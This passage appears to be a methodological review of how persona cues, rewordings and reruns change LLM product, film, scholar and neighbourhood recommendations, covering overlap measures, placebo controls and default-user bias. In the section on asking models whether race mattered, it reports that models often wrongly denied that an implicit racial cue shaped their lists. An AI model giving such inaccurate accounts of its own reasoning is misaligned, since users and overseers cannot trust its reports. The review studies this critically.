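The gap between reruns and rewordings is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of questions, and some questions have much more stable answers than others. Jack and colleagues could have avoided this problem by calculating a rerun overlap from the 20 runs of each reworded question. Some of the rewordings also change what the buyer is asking for, such as from several products ("What are the best CRMs") to one ("recommend a CRM"). If one answer names five brands and the other names one, the index for that pair cannot exceed 0.20, even if the single brand is also in the longer list.

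The figure for added constraints, 0.135, does not measure noise. A buyer in Germany may need different software from a buyer in Britain, so the list should change. Many user descriptions are more like these constraints than like synonyms. One of the variants, "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people", describes the buyer as much as the product. The figure therefore fits the personalisation view at least as well as the ordinary-variation view.

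More reasoning made little difference. At high effort, overlap between reruns was 0.04 higher for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 lower for Claude. Jack and colleagues attribute only between −0.015 and +0.005 to the effort itself, but they don't explain how they separated it from other influences. For rewordings, they report an effect of at most 0.05 in either direction. That figure must come from GPT-5.4-mini alone, because they did not run the rewordings on Claude at high effort. They argue that extra reasoning helps a model settle on an answer when only one is correct, whereas a question about the best CRM has many acceptable answers.

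All four authors work at Unusual, a startup that companies pay to help shape how AI models describe them. According to its page at Y Combinator, one of its investors, Unusual publishes material written for language models and reports on why models make their recommendations. SiliconANGLE's *Unusual raises $3.6M to shape how AI models talk about brands* (2026) contrasts this with rival services that judge success by whether a brand ranks high in the results. Jack and colleagues conclude that counting brand mentions over a fixed set of prompts is unreliable, which is a criticism of those rivals. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding low overlap, so it matters whether researchers elsewhere find it too.

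### Reruns in other systems

Outputs do vary this way, at least when the same prompt is repeated. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They sent 200 questions to each service 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. The average index for two answers to the same question was 0.60, near the top of the range Jack and colleagues found, and the two answers named a different first item 32 percent of the time.

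Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They asked 117 product questions that real users had typed into chatbots, each three times. The average index was 0.421 for Google's AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. These figures understate the overlap because the calculation treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues merged different names for the same item, and their questions also covered facts, health and science, where answers may be more settled.

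ChatGPT's rerun overlap was therefore 0.63 in one study and 0.178 in the other. Because rerun overlap depends on the questions, settings and matching rules, researchers have to measure it under the same conditions as the persona result they compare it with. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran ChatGPT at temperature zero, where repeated lists should differ much less than they do on a public website, so neither figure can substitute for the rerun overlap missing from their study. In *Ask Again*, questions that the researchers wrote had more stable answers than questions from existing datasets, so a persona study that uses only prompts written by its own researchers may underestimate the variation that ordinary users see.

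The lowest overlap comes from long reports. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one cybersecurity prompt ten times to Google's Deep Research, which searches the web at length and writes a report with citations. A typical report had about 5,300 words, 162 named entities (such as organisations, products and hacking groups) and 79 cited web addresses. The median index between two reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations, which means that two reports of typical size shared about 35 entities and one or two citations.

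Each new report also added entities that the earlier ones had not mentioned, and the total showed little sign of levelling off by the tenth. The citation figure is strict because it counts two addresses for the same document as different sources. The study used one prompt and one system, so it cannot show what is normal for such reports, but it shows how little two answers to an identical request can share.

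App recommendations are more stable. Motger and colleagues collected repeated lists from ten models across 100 tasks, and the lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.678. The four commercial models averaged 0.804, and the six open models, which ran on the researchers' own computer, averaged 0.594. Model averages ranged from 0.500 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.883 for Mistral Large.

The task mattered more than the model. Lists of apps for streaming music had an average overlap of 0.905, while lists for changing fonts averaged 0.298. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most stable models overall, had an overlap of 0.326 for fonts.

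### Why lists vary more than single answers

A few apps dominate music streaming, whereas many little-known apps change fonts, and none of them is an obvious choice. This can greatly affect overlap. Suppose a model asked for 20 apps includes each of ten particular apps 95 percent of the time and fills the remaining places at random from a separate group of equally suitable apps. Two lists will have an index of about 0.84 if the group has 12 members and about 0.42 if it has 40.

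The same pattern appears in the other studies. In Pykälä and Kaski's reports, the most stable entities were countries and other geopolitical actors and known hacking groups, which come from fairly small sets. Security products and software names come from very large sets and hardly overlapped. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that rank-biased overlap was about 0.2 higher for objective questions than for subjective ones, after adjusting for other differences between the questions. Requests for film recommendations are subjective and have thousands of possible answers, so they are probably among the less stable kinds.

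A single answer stays the same as long as one candidate is much more likely than the others. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), Gemini's answers to repeated questions flipped, for example from yes to no, for 15 to 20 percent of queries. A list is less stable because it depends on many such choices. If each of 20 places had an independent 95 percent chance of staying the same, all 20 would stay the same only 36 percent of the time. The places are not actually independent, since earlier titles influence later ones. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the marketing research company SparkToro found less than a one in 100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search features would return the same list of brands twice.

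Web search also adds variation, because the model may read different pages each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the websites cited in repeated answers had an average index of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The effect on the recommendations is less clear. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that answers were more alike when their sources were more alike, with a correlation of 0.55 for Gemini. Part of that correlation may come from the questions, since a question with a well-known answer is likely to produce similar sources and similar answers each time.

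Busch-Geertsema and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing runs of the same question. Runs that shared more sources had only slightly more similar answers. Even when two ChatGPT runs used the same search query and cited the same websites, the rank-biased overlap between their lists averaged 0.82, so something other than the visible sources was still changing the lists.

Motger and colleagues tested the effect of search by turning it on and off for the four commercial models. With search on, rerun overlap fell from 0.823 to 0.775. Gemini accounted for most of the drop, falling from 0.746 to 0.577, while the average for the other three barely changed.

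Jack and colleagues believe that unstable retrieval drives unstable recommendations, and they write that the setting with the most consistent websites also had the most consistent brands. Their own results contradict this, since Claude retrieved more consistent websites at high effort but recommended slightly less consistent brands. The companion paper *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Between 43 and 52 percent of the brands that Claude models recommended did not appear in the recorded searches, compared with 8 to 29 percent for OpenAI's models. If Claude often recommends brands that it learned about in training, more consistent search results would do little to make its recommendations more consistent. Search therefore seems to add some variation, but the number of nearly equal candidates probably matters more.

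### Finding an effect despite the noise

Low rerun overlap makes a persona effect harder to see, but it is not evidence that there is none. Adding to a prompt can change lists far more than rerunning it does. Motger and colleagues also asked for apps by a stated criterion, such as cost or privacy. For the commercial models, lists produced with a criterion had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.607 with lists produced without one. For the same 16 tasks, the average overlap between reruns without a criterion was 0.823.

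A criterion also made reruns less alike, by 0.038 on average across all ten models and by 0.112 for security and privacy. Persona cues might do the same, so researchers should measure rerun overlap with the cue as well as without it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula for comparing two search services that would also work for two prompts, *A* and *B*:

difference = ½ × (rerun overlap of *A* + rerun overlap of *B*) − overlap between *A* and *B*

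The result is zero on average if both prompts produce the same mixture of lists. Suppose rerun overlap is 0.60 for the neutral prompt and 0.40 for the prompt with a cue, and the overlap between the two prompts is 0.48. Compared with the neutral reruns alone, the cue seems to lower overlap by 0.12. The formula gives only 0.02, because most of the drop comes from the cue making lists less repeatable. Jack and colleagues use a similar subtraction in their persona audit.

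Averaging over many prompts can reveal a small but real difference. Suppose a description lowers overlap by 0.03 on average, but the drop varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.063, twice the size of the effect. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.009 and the effect is clear. Running one prompt hundreds of times measures the effect for that prompt only. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of simply adding words to the prompt, so even a study with 1,000 prompts needs a placebo cue.

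Yang and colleagues' results show that sample size can matter. With 100 patient descriptions, they did not find in any test that changing or removing gender mattered more than a paraphrase, and they caution that this does not prove there was no effect. They then used 4,472 short biographies and asked two Qwen models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's shifted the models towards "nurse" by about 0.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other). For the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so the bias would have been easy to miss by counting changed answers. It was detectable because it consistently went in one direction.

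The Jaccard index measures how many titles changed, but not which ones. Researchers who already have repeated lists can find this out by counting how often each title appears. If *The Notebook* were in two of 50 neutral lists and 30 of 50 lists for an introvert, random variation would be a very unlikely explanation, even if any two neutral lists had little in common. Another 50 lists with a placebo cue would help show whether the word "introvert" caused the increase or whether any added description would have done the same.

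## Does a persona change the list more than a repeat or a rewording would?

In a study of simulated buyers, Jack and colleagues compared changing the persona with repeating the same prompt. They described ten buyers, including an American solo founder without outside investors, a procurement executive at a large American company and a finance manager in Germany. Each prompt began with "I'm a" and one of the descriptions, followed by a question such as which customer-management software is best. GPT-5.4-mini answered eight questions at both low and high reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four at low effort. They ran every combination of buyer, question, model and effort level ten times, for 2,000 runs in total.

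These are the average Jaccard indices for the recommended brands:

| Setting | Same buyer | Different buyers | Drop (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.26) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so changing the buyer seems to have changed the brands more than asking again did. The intervals are probably too narrow, though, because they account for the choice of questions, of which there were only four or eight, but not for the choice of buyers.

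The buyers also differed greatly in how repeatable their lists were. The index for repeats was 0.65 for an American e-commerce operator and 0.27 for the German finance manager. The finance manager's repeated lists had less in common than GPT-5.4-mini's lists for two different buyers typically did. Jack and colleagues suggest that few products suit a narrowly defined buyer, whereas a finance manager in Germany could use German, European or global software.

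### Which brands changed

Jack and colleagues also sorted brands by prominence and calculated a "swap rate" for each tier (1 minus the index between different buyers). The rate was 0.20 to 0.29 for category leaders such as Salesforce. It was highest for mid-market brands, at 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, 0.67 at low effort and 0.39 for Claude. They explain that a model recommends the leaders to nearly everyone and obscure brands to hardly anyone, so mid-market brands are where the buyer's description can make a difference.

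At the highest swap rate, 0.75, the persona description replaced about 60 percent of the mid-market brands, not up to 75 percent as the paper states. A swap rate of 0.75 means a Jaccard index of 0.25, and two sets of equal size with that index share 40 percent of their brands. By the same conversion, 11 to 17 percent of the leading brands changed.

Some of the mid-market change would have happened without a persona. The swap rates include the variation between repeats, because each tier had too few brands to measure that variation reliably and subtract it. Mid-market products probably also vary the most from run to run, since many of them are about equally suitable.

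Claude's tier figures are hard to reconcile with its overall index between buyers, which was 0.222, because its index was at least 0.61 in every tier with a published figure. For any two sets, the overall index is a weighted average of the tier indices, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Most of the brands Claude recommended may have been in tiers without a published figure or missing from the list of 533 classified brands. Or the calculation may have treated two buyers with no brands in a tier as a perfect match. In either case, the published tier figures leave out much of what changed between buyers.

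### Repeats, rewordings and the missing conditions

The overlap between different buyers may be lower partly because those figures come from pools of ten runs, while the same-buyer figures come from pools of five. The same-buyer figures are about 0.09 lower than those for single runs in the rewording study by Jack and colleagues. If pooling caused that difference, and each doubling of the pool lowers the index by the same amount, going from five runs to ten would lower it by another 0.04. The effect of the buyer would then be 0.08 to 0.16 instead of 0.12 to 0.20. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different questions, but it suggests that the buyer's description did matter more than a repeat.

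Describing a different buyer may have changed the brands less than rephrasing the question did, although some of the rephrasings also changed how many products the buyer was asking for. Two buyers' lists had an overlap index of 0.22 to 0.35, compared with 0.288 for two rewordings of one question. But the persona figure comes from pools of ten runs and the rewording figure from single runs. If pooling lowers overlap, two buyers' single lists would have had more in common than 0.22 to 0.35 suggests.

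To tell whether the persona or its wording changed the lists, the researchers would have needed two descriptions of the same buyer, such as "I own a small business in London" and "I run a small London company". If the lists for those two prompts differed as much as the lists for a London owner and a German finance manager, the wording would explain the result.

The main design has no neutral prompt either, so it shows how much the buyers' lists differ from one another but not how much any of them differs from the list for a buyer who gives no description. In a small side test with one buyer, Jack and colleagues changed "I'm a" to "Acting as a" or left out the prefix, and the overlap between repeats varied by 0.04 in either direction. That overlap measures how repeatable the lists were under each wording, not how similar they were across wordings. It is also unclear whether leaving out the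 prefix removed the whole description or only its first words.

Studies that give each buyer different questions cannot separate the effect of the buyer from the effect of the question. In the pilot in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, two questions from the same simulated buyer had a word overlap of 0.042, and two questions from different buyers had an overlap of 0.041. The questions varied so much that they would have hidden any effect of the buyer.

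### Recommending scholars to different people

Part of the buyers' effect was geographical. Some brands appeared mainly when the description mentioned a country, such as the payroll software BrightPay for a British buyer and the accounting software lexoffice for a German one. Location also stands out in a much larger study. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 models to recommend scientists. The prompts assigned the model one of two roles, a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. They also varied the language (English, German or Spanish), the field, the subfield, the seniority of the scientists and the number of names requested. Each model answered all 2,160 prompts ten times, for a total of 928,800 answers.

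The researchers calculated how much of the variance in each outcome came from each part of the prompt. The persona's country accounted for 31 percent of the variance in the recommended scientists' geographic diversity, 24 percent in their ethnic diversity, which the researchers inferred from names, and 22 percent in whether they worked in the persona's country. The list of criteria never mentioned that country, so the prompt didn't specify whether a student in Ecuador, for example, wanted an Ecuadorian adviser. Local scientists were about 18 percentage points more common for a persona in Japan than for one in Germany, and 30 points less common for one in Ecuador than for one in Germany.

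The role and the language barely affected any outcome. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that, except for location, what someone asks shapes the recommendations far more than who asks. Some of this difference comes from how the outcomes are calculated, as they acknowledge for diversity. A list with one name has no diversity, so the number of names requested is bound to explain much of the variance.

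Students and directors could have got entirely different names even though role showed no influence, as long as the two sets of recommended people were equally diverse and equally prominent. The analysis also adds up the average effects of each part of the prompt, so a role that raised diversity in physics and lowered it in psychology could appear to do nothing. The researchers calculated the overlap between repeats of each prompt. Doing the same for prompts that differ only in role would show whether the names changed, and it would need no new answers from the models.

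### Control personas

To account for the effect of wording, Luz de Araujo and Roth gave seven models 30 control personas alongside 162 real ones. The controls were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, such as "useful helper" and "supportive aide". They also tested each model with no persona. The models answered questions on general knowledge, social bias, attitudes and offensive language. Decoding always selected the most probable token, so there was little random variation.

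The real personas produced more varied results than the paraphrases on every dataset and with every model. The largest accuracy gap was on a test of popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Across all three accuracy tests, GPT-4's best and worst personas were 4.58 points apart. Both models are now old. The personas' results also had a larger variance than the paraphrases' for every attitude and model. Comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases makes a wider gap between extremes likely, but variance does not grow with the number of prompts.

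On questionnaires about seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism, the choice of paraphrase for "helpful assistant" had a statistically significant effect in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude. The choice of real persona had a significant effect in 44 of them. A study without control personas would therefore have found an effect of "persona" most of the time even if it had tested only these paraphrases. However, the paraphrases may exaggerate the effect of wording, because GPT-4 wrote them and some, such as "dependable underling" and "empowering backer", do not really mean the same as the original.

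Wording also mattered for the real personas. When Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 conditions from least to most socially biased, "black person" came 79th and "African American person" came 174th. A researcher who tested only one of these terms could have reached quite a different conclusion about the group depending on which term they chose. Weeber and colleagues found a similar problem when they used names, statements and conversation histories to indicate the same identity.

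Wording matters much less when the outcome being measured is what the persona prescribes. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personas at low, moderate and high intensity and measured how strongly the models expressed them. The persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in the models' self-ratings and 89.5 percent in observers' ratings, while prompt design accounted for less than 1 percent. Telling a model to display a trait strongly specifies the outcome, but "I am an introvert" doesn't specify which films to list, so the wording can influence the list more.

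### Placebo text

Paraphrases control for the choice of words, but a persona cue also makes the prompt longer. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents, separates the effect of extra text from the effect of the persona. One group of agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received their persona instructions only at the start. A second group received them again at every step. At every step, a third group instead received a legal notice of the same length, in the same position, that contained no instructions on how to behave.

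The estimated probability that an agent's language matched its intended personality was 66.5 percent with no reminder, 62.7 percent with the irrelevant legal notice and 87.3 percent with the persona reminder. The reminder's effect looks larger when compared with the notice (24.6 percentage points) than with no text (20.8 points), because the notice moved the agents slightly away from their personas. On a separate measure of behaviour, the notice had a small effect that was just statistically significant (p = 0.041), based on three personas with five runs each.

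A placebo text may itself change the answers, so a study needs more than one. *The Quine Test* (2026), which gives models written self-descriptions as system prompts, uses unrelated prose in two styles as placebos. One describes everyday scenes, and the other explains physical processes as an encyclopedia would. Each comes in three lengths, from about 100 to almost 2,000 words, to match the self-descriptions. If both styles change the answers equally, length is the likely cause, and if only one does, its style or subject must matter. The study also moves some descriptions from the system prompt to the user's message, since a text's position can affect the answers too.

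### Control accounts in web search

Researchers who studied personalised web search also had to tell real differences from noise. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) created sets of accounts that differed in one feature and added a duplicate of one account to each set. To test gender, for example, they used a male account, an account marked "other" and two identical female accounts. All four sent the same 120 searches at the same moment, every day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise.

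They also removed other sources of noise. All the accounts used the same data centre, because different centres could return different results. They waited 11 minutes between searches, after finding that someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" saw shops in Hawaii. Earlier messages in a conversation could affect a chatbot's answers in the same way, so researchers should start a new conversation for every run.

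The gender and age in a user's profile, the browser and the search history had no effect beyond the noise on either Google or Bing. Location had an effect, with an average index between places of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, or less than one changed result in ten. In a separate test with 200 real Google users, a result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a user's account and a control account than between two control accounts. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 points. Without the controls, the ordinary differences between accounts would also have counted as personalisation.

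Hannák and colleagues could detect such small effects with one duplicate account because search results were so stable. In one of their tests, two identical Google set-ups had an average index of 0.998, so 0.91 stands out. One duplicate list would not be enough for a language model. If a chatbot's repeated lists have an index of 0.55, researchers would have to average over many prompts and repeats to detect a change of the same size.

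### A design that separates the effects

Suppose researchers want to know whether "I am an introvert" changes a list of 20 films. They could send every request in three versions: the neutral prompt, the same prompt with the introvert cue, and the same prompt with a placebo cue such as "I am a left-hander". They would run each version ten times in mixed order, so that any change in the provider's system affects all three alike. Comparing single lists in pairs might then give these averages, which are invented for illustration:

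| Lists compared | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Neutral and neutral | 0.55 |
| Introvert and introvert | 0.49 |
| Placebo and placebo | 0.51 |
| Neutral and introvert | 0.38 |
| Neutral and placebo | 0.42 |
| Introvert and placebo | 0.47 |

A study with only a neutral list and an introvert's list would report the index of 0.38. The two lists share about 11 titles, so introversion seems to have replaced nine of the 20 films. But two neutral lists already differ by about six. The formula that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used for search services, which subtracts the overlap between two conditions from their average rerun overlap, gives

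introvert against neutral: ½ × (0.55 + 0.49) − 0.38 = 0.14

placebo against neutral: ½ × (0.55 + 0.51) − 0.42 = 0.11

Most of the effect came from adding any personal detail at all, and only 0.03 is left for introversion. Comparing the introvert's lists directly with the placebo lists gives the same answer:

introvert against placebo: ½ × (0.49 + 0.51) − 0.47 = 0.03

The two methods do not always agree. If the index between introvert and placebo lists had been 0.35, the direct comparison would have given 0.15. Both cues would then have moved the lists about equally far from the neutral ones but towards different films, and subtracting one effect from the other would have hidden a large difference. The direct comparison is therefore the better main result. A difference this large could also mean that the placebo was poor, perhaps because the model started recommending films with left-handed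 heroes. Using several placebo cues, and several ways of saying that someone is an introvert, would guard against this.

The remaining 0.03 might still be chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a permutation test for changes in a model's output. They measure similarity of meaning, but the test also works with the Jaccard index. For one film request, it would go as follows:

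1. Calculate the difference between the ten introvert lists and the ten placebo lists with the formula above.
2. Mix the 20 lists, divide them at random into two groups of ten and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 999.
4. Count how many of the random divisions gave a difference at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of divisions plus 1.

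The result is the p-value. If the word "introvert" has no more effect than the placebo, the real division is like any random division and should not stand out. Rauba and colleagues stress that researchers must shuffle whole outputs, not similarity scores. Each list is compared with many others, so one unusual list lowers many scores at once, and a test that treated those scores as independent would be unreliable. With many film requests, researchers would shuffle the lists separately for each request and average the differences, so that lists for one director never mix with lists for another.

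The number of runs limits how low the p-value can go. With three runs of each version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six lists into two groups of three, and the formula gives the same value when the groups trade places. The smallest possible p-value for a single request is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, however strong the effect. With five runs of each version, it is 2/252, or about 0.008. A high p-value does not prove that the cue had no effect. The Jaccard index ignores order, so a test based on it would miss a cue that only moved romances to the top of the list.

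Eight questions, as in the study of buyers, would probably be too few to detect an effect of 0.03. Two hundred requests would usually be enough if the effect's standard deviation across requests is 0.15. Running three versions of each request ten times would take 6,000 runs, about as many as Jack and colleagues used to measure the effect of rewording.

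## Is the neutral prompt a fair point of comparison?

A placebo cue shows how much of a change comes from adding words to a prompt, but not whether the neutral output was a sensible starting point. A student who asks only which universities to consider still gets a list, and no list suits every student equally well. The neutral output therefore has a default user, the kind of person it happens to suit best. If such a person adds a self-description, the list may barely change. High overlap may therefore show only that the user is close to the default, while low overlap may mean that the default list never suited the user.

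### Neutral recommendations and white users

Kantharuban and colleagues looked for this kind of default in recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods. In February 2025 they sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests were written as if from students giving their grades, test scores and preferences, or from recent graduates moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago for a job. Each request asked for five recommendations.

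Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Explicit ones ended with "Keep in mind that I am" and a race. Implicit ones used features of a dialect, or mentioned a sport, club, job or hobby that the models had listed as stereotypical of white, Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans. The score was the percentage of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group, averaged over the places. These are the scores for GPT-4o's neighbourhoods:

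| User's group | No cue | Stereotypical activity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Black | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Asian | 10.6 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

The four figures in the "No cue" column all describe the same neutral recommendations. Stating a race raised the score for every group except white users. The pattern was similar for universities, where stating a race raised the score by 14 to 26 percentage points for Black students across the seven models and changed it by −0.2 to 4.7 points for white students. Dialect usually changed the score by less than two points.

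Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the neutral output favours white users, who get similar results whether or not they mention their race, while other users have to reveal more to get recommendations that fit them. The unchanged score is weak evidence for this by itself, because the model might ignore the words "I am white", or it could recommend five new neighbourhoods with the same average score as the old five.

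The racial makeup of the neighbourhoods recommended for the neutral prompt is better evidence. They were 39 to 51 percent white and 7 to 13 percent Black, depending on the model. In the 2020 census, each city's population was about 30 percent non-Hispanic white, and the three cities averaged about 19 percent Black. The neutral recommendations therefore leaned towards whiter areas. This may be partly because the "neutral" prompt already described a recent graduate with a new job, and such people may tend to live in those areas.

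The university scores are harder to compare with the population because, for every model, the neutral scores for the four groups add up to more than 100 percent. Some people must therefore count in two groups, just as US census figures can count the same person as both white and Hispanic.

### Asking the model whether race mattered

After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When non-white users had stated their race, the models almost always answered yes. When the cue was implicit, they answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time.

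Many of the "no" answers were misleading. When GPT-4o answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 15.9 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent without any cue. The difference was much larger when it answered yes, with an average of 35.6 percent. In one case, the "no" answers were consistent with the recommendations: the universities that GPT-4o Mini recommended to Black students scored 11.18 when it answered no and 11.17 without a cue. A model also writes its answer after finishing the list, and the answer is not a record of how it produced the list, so users can't rely on it to find out whether a cue had an effect.

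### Who is the default user?

Other studies also find a white default in American English, but they disagree about other traits. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared how open models and human annotators labeled texts. When the prompt included no demographic profile, all the models agreed most with white and college-educated annotators, and equally well with men and women. On age, most models trained to follow instructions were closest to the youngest annotators, while models without that training were generally closest to the oldest.

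In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models requests for medical, legal and salary advice and had them classify the user as Black, white or unknown. With no cue in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 chose white almost every time, and GPT-5.2 chose unknown. In an example from *DAIQ* (2025), a model guessed from a question about cruise travel that the user was white and highly educated.

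GPT-5.2's answer doesn't prove that its recommendations have no default user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested models on conversations that contained stereotypes about a group but didn't state the user's identity. When asked about the user, the models named that group at most 2 percent of the time. Yet a classifier applied to the internal state of one model, Gemma, identified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with Asian stereotypes, compared with 7.4 percent of those without them. The classifier may have detected the stereotyped subject matter rather than a guess about the user, but either could influence a recommendation.

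The default can also depend on the subject. In an experiment in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), Claude wrote about a nurse, and by default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Adding the words "her partner" hardly changed this, but "his partner" changed it a great deal. Another occupation might well have a male default, so a group that is close to the neutral output for one request may be far from it for another.

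Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, inferred a model's default persona from which assigned personas produced output most similar to the neutral output. They had five fairly small models write dialogue for 100 social situations, with and without descriptions of the two speakers, and compared the meanings of the texts. For most traits, the assigned personas closest to the neutral output were middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, average-looking, centrist, white and atheist. FairEval uses the same kind of measurement but interprets high similarity as fair treatment, while Tan and Lee interpret it as a sign of the model's default persona.

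Tan and Lee's inference is doubtful for some traits. In most everyday situations, an atheist would not mention religion, and neither would a speaker with no stated beliefs. Their dialogue would be similar even if the model never represented the neutral speaker as an atheist. "Average-looking" and "centrist" likewise give a writer little to add to the dialogue.

### How a default user affects the overlap

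Suppose that a model tailors its lists equally well to four racial groups. Two lists for the same group have an average Jaccard index of 0.60, and lists for two different groups have 0.20. When the prompt mentions no group, the model produces the kind of list it gives white users 70 percent of the time, and the kind it gives each other group 10 percent of the time. The average overlap with the neutral lists is then

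white users: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

each other group: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24

SNSR, the range between the groups' averages, is 0.24, larger than the 0.166 that Zhang and colleagues found for race in their film lists. The model would look unfair to three of the four groups, although everyone who states a race gets an equally well-tailored list. If the model ignored race and always produced the list for white users, every group would have an overlap of 0.60 and SNSR would be zero. These scores would be better, but three groups would get recommendations meant for white users.

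The people at a disadvantage in the original example are Black, Hispanic and Asian users who don't mention their race. Overlap can't show this, because the list they receive is the standard. The gap could be wider at temperature zero, the setting Zhang and colleagues used, because a model that always picks the most probable token might produce the white users' list every time. The averages would then be 0.60 and 0.20 if the lists within each group still varied as much.

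A low score for one group may therefore come from the model's default rather than from how it treats people who state their identity. Repeating the neutral prompt doesn't help separate these causes, because every repeat has the same default.

### Stereotype or personalisation

If the neutral list suits white users best, moving away from it could help other users, but it could also give them a stereotyped list. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use a person's identity only when that person wants it to, and should say so when it does. Their explicit cue, "Keep in mind that I am Black", comes close to an instruction, so a changed list is easy to defend. A change is harder to defend when the user only mentions a sport, because that is not an instruction and people of any race may play it.

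The recommendations could be narrow even for users who want their race taken into account. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black population, compared with over 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In their explanations, models described universities to Asian students as focused on science and technology, but told Black students about agricultural programmes. The mentions of agriculture may partly reflect the names of some historically Black universities, such as North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University.

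To test whether a description helps a model match an individual's views, researchers need that person's own answers. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 real people to 55 World Values Survey questions. Seven models answered the same questions, either with no information about the person or with a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent. The profile brought the answers closer to the person's own for five of the seven models. The average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1.

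Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to stereotyping. In 81 percent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with a profile were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another group member chosen at random would be closer about 50 percent of the time.

However, someone who knows only a person's age, education and so on can hardly do better than guess what such people usually think, so a good prediction from this information should be close to the group's typical answers. The 81 percent shows how little the profile reveals about an individual, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model misused it.

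Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation moved GPT-5.1's answers away from the group but no closer to the person. Its figure fell from 81 to 32 percent, but the correlation with the person's own answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, below the 0.58 it had with no information.

### Can one cue stand for a persona?

A study that compares neutral lists with lists for "a Black user" usually conveys the user's race in only one way. Weeber and colleagues tested whether the choice of cue matters by conveying each of ten personas with all six of their cues, from names to conversation histories. Seven models answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as health, salaries and personal disputes, giving more than 10 million responses.

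The results for any two cues have correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, but the cues may not be interchangeable. The correlations were calculated across all the questions, and the question largely determines the answer. Someone with severe chest pain should see a doctor whichever cue the prompt contains. Results can therefore be highly correlated even if different cues change the advice for different groups.

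The cues did give different results. For each cue, Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons between groups, one for each combination of a task with gender, race or age. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one of the 24 comparisons, explicit statements in the user's message in 20, and real conversation histories in nine. Another cue gave exactly the same differences as the histories in only two of those nine. In two tasks, explicit statements reversed the direction of the differences between Black and white users that often appeared with histories.

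The count for histories is less certain than the others. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations per persona and did not control their topics, so a difference between two groups may come from the topics of a few conversations.

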